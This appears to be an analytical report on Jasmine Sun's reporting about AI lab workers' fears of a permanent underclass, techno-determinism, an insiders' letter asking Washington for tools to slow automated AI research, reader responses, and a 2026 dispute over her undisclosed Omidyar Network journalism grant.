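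The man at the workshop made an argument about who deserves to rule, whereas the man on the walk was mainly curious about something else. Sun says both men were influential, but that such views are rare and she doesn't think most people at the labs share them. She withholds their names, so nobody else can judge their influence.

Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours, wondered whether people who talk like this are just posturing. Sun replied that even exaggerated talk affects what people do. As evidence, she cited people choosing jobs because they fear the underclass, but she gave no example of anyone building or funding something different because they want AI to take over.

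### A stake in the future

Some researchers also want to secure their own future before it is too late. According to Sun, people who believe that AGI will make labour worthless see shares in a frontier lab as insurance. If AGI arrives, wages could collapse everywhere, even in well-paid jobs in other industries, but the shares would be worth a fortune just when their owners could no longer earn a living.

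Sun argues that this fear is draining talent from universities and independent organisations. A close friend doing a computer science PhD at Berkeley told her that about half the students in the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early to work at AI labs, and had even chosen dissertation research that would help them get hired. Sun has also seen many independent writers and policy thinkers leave for the labs. This bothers her because people can't credibly criticise a lab that employs them. She says anyone who does journalism or policy advocacy on a lab's payroll will rightly look like a shill.

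The figure of half a cohort is one friend's estimate for one group of students, and it doesn't establish why they left. The labs pay far more than a university does. Sun accepts that "people like money" is part of the explanation, but she thinks too many people are going to a handful of companies for money alone to explain it. In many private conversations, she has heard people express a fear of being left behind. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, also told her on the record that people feel there won't be many chances to make money in the future, and that they take these jobs even when they find the work distasteful.

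A comparison with earlier booms would help. If companies hired PhD students away at a similar rate before anyone talked about a permanent underclass, the fear of one probably adds little to the number who leave.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may provide another test. Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that it was about to make many employees millionaires, if not billionaires. People who joined mainly to escape the underclass will have escaped it once they can sell their shares, so more of them should feel free to leave. If nearly all of them stay, they presumably either want more than a few million dollars or have other reasons for being there.

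### "If I don't do it, they're going to do it"

Sun finds another answer, techno-determinism, more disturbing than the dream of abundance. Many people in AI believe that somebody will build a technology whatever any one person or company decides. A worried Anthropic researcher may reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic left the race, so it seems better to stay, make the technology safer and own some of the shares.

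This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Sun's view that very few people can build frontier AI. If researchers are that scarce, a lab can't easily replace one, and a resignation should slow it down. A determinist could answer that a rival would then take the lead. That is a reasonable point about the race as a whole, but a weaker excuse for an individual researcher, who may have more influence than determinists assume.

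Techno-determinists also draw different lessons from the same belief. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, wrote that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. Believing this gives them a reason to hurry and relieves them of most of the blame. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", but thinks it is unclear whether our institutions are mature enough to handle the power. Because he considers the outcome still open, the next few years seem decisive to him. Clark told Sun that whether AI creates an underclass is "basically a societal choice".

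Sun heard a similar determinism in China, where she finished writing the essay, but there it sounded more like resignation. Her relatives could hardly imagine resisting AI, because the government supports it and crushes protest. Her aunt works for a state-owned company and thinks a chatbot could do the work of two employees. Yet she doesn't expect layoffs, because the state has promised workers at such companies that they won't lose their jobs to AI.

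At Anthropic, Sun found people who were proud of their company but uneasy about what it was doing. Some engineers left several coding agents running overnight and talked about a world without work while working 80-hour weeks. Staff had pledged billions of dollars to nonprofits, many of which try to prevent AI catastrophes. They insisted that a good future was possible, but often seemed unsure whether it was likely or whether they were helping to bring it about. In November 2026 the Times published another essay by Sun, about a year of talking to Anthropic employees, and the essay led to a dispute over disclosure.

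That month, a former employee described the same unease under his own name. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalls joining Anthropic in October 2024, leading a research infrastructure team and quitting about three months before writing the letter. He believes that the company chooses altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But if people think their lab is more likely than its rivals to do good, they come to see keeping it ahead as a good deed, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Zarkesh says Anthropic first doubted whether it should do research that makes AI more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

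This clarifies a point from Sun's private talks. The hope of making AI safer and the fear that someone else will build it together give a conscientious researcher a reason to go faster, even though they can sound like a reluctant compromise. Zarkesh left partly over these doubts, so the letter may not represent people who stayed. The same caution applies to Jacob Coxon's warnings on leaving Anthropic, which reached 100 million people on social media, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Sun's interviews are valuable here because they include people who still work at the labs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company, by then worth $1 trillion, was losing some of the allies who had helped to make it.

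Employees who stayed also spoke up in public. On 28 July 2026, less than two months after Sun's interview with 80,000 Hours appeared, 1,134 people at leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and their number soon passed 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to the letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so.

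The signatories accept the part of techno-determinism that Sun heard most often. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their argument that no single company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. The way out is an agreement that each side can trust the others to keep. People who think the path of technology is fixed would see no point in asking for such an agreement, so at least some insiders believe they are stuck in a race that governments could change.

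The letter is better evidence than overheard remarks that worry is widespread, since more than a thousand people signed it. But it is about AI that automates AI research, so it doesn't show that the signatories share the bleak view of jobs that Sun heard. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz strongly endorses the request and takes the letter as proof that many employees are "terrified" of how fast things will go. Some may be, but others may have signed because the request is modest. The signatories ask for ways to slow down later without committing anyone to slowing down now, so researchers can sign and keep training new models.

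## How readers and insiders responded

Hunter Walk, a San Francisco venture capitalist, read Sun's essay on slang in September 2025 with advice from his daughter's school in mind. The head of the upper school had told parents that "it might not be true, but it is real". Walk took this to mean that a teenage girl really feels her fears even if they are neither logical nor likely, and that a parent who starts with the facts will make no progress. He suspected that the same applies to adults. He called Sun a wonderful writer and did not doubt that what she described was real, but he asked whether it was also true.

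Walk thought the people in the essay might be misreading their own situation because they live in an echo chamber, compete for status and look for safety. He also thought the mood might be limited to a "narrow (but influential) segment" of the city, meaning very online people between 18 and 32 who expect the most from AI. He compared talk about "tech" to the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man describes the whole animal from the one part he touches.

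Sun's essay doesn't show how widely the mood is shared. She chose the vocabulary from the memes that dominated Twitter that year and set her scenes in a sauna, a book club and a happy hour. Her later interviews with lab researchers of many political views suggest the worry about jobs has spread well beyond the people who use the slang. But Sun has written much less about employees of older, larger tech companies. In the slang essay they appear mainly as the caricatured "NPC", and she doesn't say what they think about AI.

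### Jokes that change careers

Walk had at least thought the feelings were sincere. Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours nine months later, was more suspicious. After Sun described people who don't mind whether humans stay in charge, and others who think nobody can stop AI, Qureshi said she might be jaded but suspected "some kind of mixture of posturing, edgy humour, irony". If so, Sun had mistaken an aesthetic choice for a set of beliefs.

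Sun agreed that the permanent underclass is in many ways an edgy joke. But she said she would not have written her Times essay about it without "lots and lots of conversations" with young workers who had tried to get jobs at AI labs specifically because they feared being trapped. She allowed that they might just have been worried about having less money once AI does most of the work. The difference hardly matters to her argument, because either worry sends them to the same few employers.

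Sociologists call this idea the Thomas theorem, after William and Dorothy Thomas, who wrote in 1928 that if people define situations as real, those situations have real consequences. It is a good answer to Qureshi about the underclass, since someone who picks a career because of a joke is taking it at least partly seriously. It doesn't answer Walk, because people also change jobs over mistaken beliefs. Their career moves are evidence that they are worried, but don't show that the worry is justified. Sun also didn't estimate how many people had chosen a career for this reason.

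Sun's reply also moved away from the workers Qureshi had asked about. They fear the underclass and want to protect themselves from an AI future, whereas the men who shrugged at human control seemed content to let one happen. Sun took these men seriously because, she argued, it is very hard to make progress on AI safety policy if people can't even agree that humans should stay in control of their governments, or that it is possible to decide which technologies to build. But her argument depends on whether the men mean what they say. A man who says outrageous things on a walk may be sensible in a meeting with regulators, and Sun's off-the-record conversations can't show which behavior matters more, so they don't resolve Qureshi's suspicion.

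### What readers wrote under the essays

The people who comment on Sun's newsletter chose to read her, so they are a poor guide to public opinion, but some of their criticism is good. Under the AGI essay on jasmi.news, a self-described AGI sceptic was annoyed that sceptics were "so underrepresented in this debate". Sun had turned to Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and François Chollet for a more measured view. She had quoted Narayanan and Kapoor's joke that AI companies were "pivoting from creating gods to building products", and had presented Chollet as a holdout against weaker definitions of AGI. The reader disagreed with almost everything these three write, presumably thinking that they conceded too much.

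The reader instead offered a reading list from 2019, which they said still explained the mindset of "your AGI bro on the street". It included Maciej Cegłowski's talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that when tech executives imagine a superintelligence pursuing its goal at any cost, they are really describing how their own companies behave. Much as Sun does, both writers explain a belief by looking at the people who hold it, though they are much less sympathetic to those people.

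This is a fair complaint about the essay, because Sun had deliberately sought out believers. But she saw almost the opposite problem in the wider debate, and worried in the essay that many of the strongest thinkers about society and politics still regarded language models as "buggy auto-complete". She also criticised tech critics who are so afraid of "critihype", meaning criticism that ends up spreading a company's hype, that they no longer try to anticipate what a technology might do. Both views could be right, since sceptics may be scarce among people who build AI and common in the circles that Sun wanted to hear more from.

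Another comment improves on the essay's history of definitions by distinguishing two "language games", a philosopher's term for different ways of using the same words. In one, people ask where AI should go or will inevitably end up in the long run. In the other, they list the things humans can do that current AI can't, then choose the one they consider most important as the test.

The second game would explain why definitions of AGI keep changing even if nobody is deliberately lowering the standard. Each time a machine acquires an ability, people who define AGI by what machines still can't do have to choose a different ability. Sun later made a similar point about clever people who turned to agency once language models caught up with their intelligence.

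The slang essay drew a harsher diagnosis. One reader, who admitted to watching "from a distance", saw in it the symptoms of a collective nervous breakdown and "total sweaty desperation". The reader's list of causes was mostly about ordinary economics:

- coding jobs that need less and less skill
- too many coders
- workers who were losing power and their share of the industry's income
- diminishing returns from building ever larger AI models

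The first three causes are reasons to be anxious whether or not AGI is near, and they support the suspicion that jokes about an underclass are partly about a bad job market. The fourth would make people fear that AI is about to disappoint, which is the opposite of the fear Sun described. It also looks like the weakest explanation, given how much coding agents improved over the following year.

A shorter comment under the same essay reads, in full, "I'm a high agency NPC". The joke points to a type of person missing from the slang, someone who shows enormous initiative while following the same script as everyone else in town. That would reasonably describe many founders who boast about working 996.

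### How the underclass essay travelled

Sun's Times essay on the permanent underclass prompted other discussions within weeks. The blog New Savanna discussed it under the heading "The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse", which sounds more certain than Sun did, since she had called an underclass a policy choice. In June, Truex used the phrase "permanent underclass" as the title of an interview with her.

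Qureshi opened her interview with the essay's line about the median person being "screwed". She assumed that it covered outcomes ranging from job disruption at the moderate end to threats to all of humanity at the extreme. This was a natural reading for 80,000 Hours, which has long worried about such threats, but the essay is about work and wealth. Sun distinguished the two in her answer, saying that the consensus she had found was about job losses.

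In both June interviews, Sun toned down talk of a permanent underclass, a phrase she had helped make famous. Her own argument makes this awkward, because if memes influence where young people look for work, a Times essay explaining one to millions of readers may influence them too. Some of those readers had never heard of the underclass and now have a reason to worry about it.

Sun lists appearances on the podcasts Odd Lots (finance), Hard Fork (technology) and Sinica (China), and she also discussed the beliefs of AI builders on Galaxy Brain. These invitations show that editors and hosts found her account interesting, but they are weaker evidence that it is accurate, partly because some came from publications she writes for. Galaxy Brain belongs to The Atlantic, and The New York Times launched Hard Fork.

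### The dispute over Omidyar's money

The criticism that reached furthest beyond the AI world concerned Sun's financial disclosure. On 18 November 2026, a day after announcing that it had hired Sun, the Times published her essay about a year of conversations with Anthropic employees. ZeroHedge, an American financial blog, then reported that an Anthropic shareholder had paid her about $50,000 earlier in the year and that the essay didn't mention the payment. The fullest available summary of that report is 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026).

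The shareholder is Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation. It bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares in March 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its assets. The stake was worth more than $55 million when Anthropic's shares began trading. Omidyar Network also takes credit for assembling a group of charities that invested in Anthropic and helping the company keep its social commitments.

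ZeroHedge emphasized the essay's timing, and it had the date right. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, the day the essay appeared, and that it expected trading to start the next day. At that price, the 980 million shares on sale were worth about $81 billion. But the essay asked whether Anthropic could keep to its safety mission as a listed company, which gave an editor an obvious and innocent reason to run it that week.

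The payment was an ordinary journalism grant. *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)* offered up to five freelancers $50,000 each, made up of $8,000 a month for six months and $2,000 for travel. In return, they were to publish one story a month. They also got access to Omidyar Network's staff, grantees and partners. Omidyar Network says its reporters keep full editorial control, and the job advertisement on Mediabistro also ruled out editorial discretion for the funder.

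The arrangement was public. Omidyar Network named Sun when it announced the residents, and by June 2026 Sun was thanking the programme on her newsletter's introductory page, along with two other backers and her paying subscribers. ZeroHedge offered no direct evidence that any investor had interfered with the essay. *NYTimes* (Strom, 2026), a post on the conservative site HotAir, wrongly referred to "Anthropic funding" in its headline. The money came from a shareholder in the company.

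Even so, the Times should have told its readers about the residency, since few will have looked at the introductory page of Sun's newsletter. She held it in the first half of 2026, so she was probably receiving Omidyar's money during part of the year in which she was talking to Anthropic's staff. The essay was about whether the company's mission would survive its listing, a subject Omidyar says it works on as an investor. None of this makes the essay wrong, and in April, during the same residency, Sun had pressed Anthropic about redistribution in her underclass essay. But a funder can influence a writer without editing her, because she may want another grant. A one-sentence disclosure under the essay would have let readers weigh that for themselves. ZeroHedge's report contained no response from the Times.

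ZeroHedge also made a weaker charge, that Sun had received money from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell's main funders include Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the centre had not paid for the Anthropic essay. It had funded a story about data centres in August, which disclosed the grant. This seems a sufficient answer about the essay, but it doesn't address the complaint about Omidyar.

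Other newsrooms had already faced the same problem. In August 2026, Fox News's *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026) reported that Time and The Verge had AI reporters paid by a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor and were not telling readers. Earlier, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News had written a story that mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks and helps fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained to NBC about the story, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

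OpenAI objected that critics of AI were paying for the coverage, while Fox News and ZeroHedge objected that the donors had a stake in an AI company. Both can be true of the same donors, because some people who worry about AI invested in Anthropic as the lab they trusted most. Readers who learn that such a donor paid for an article still can't tell whether to expect it to be too hard on the industry or too kind to Anthropic. Sun also needs Anthropic's employees to keep talking to her, and that dependence is harder to disclose than a grant.
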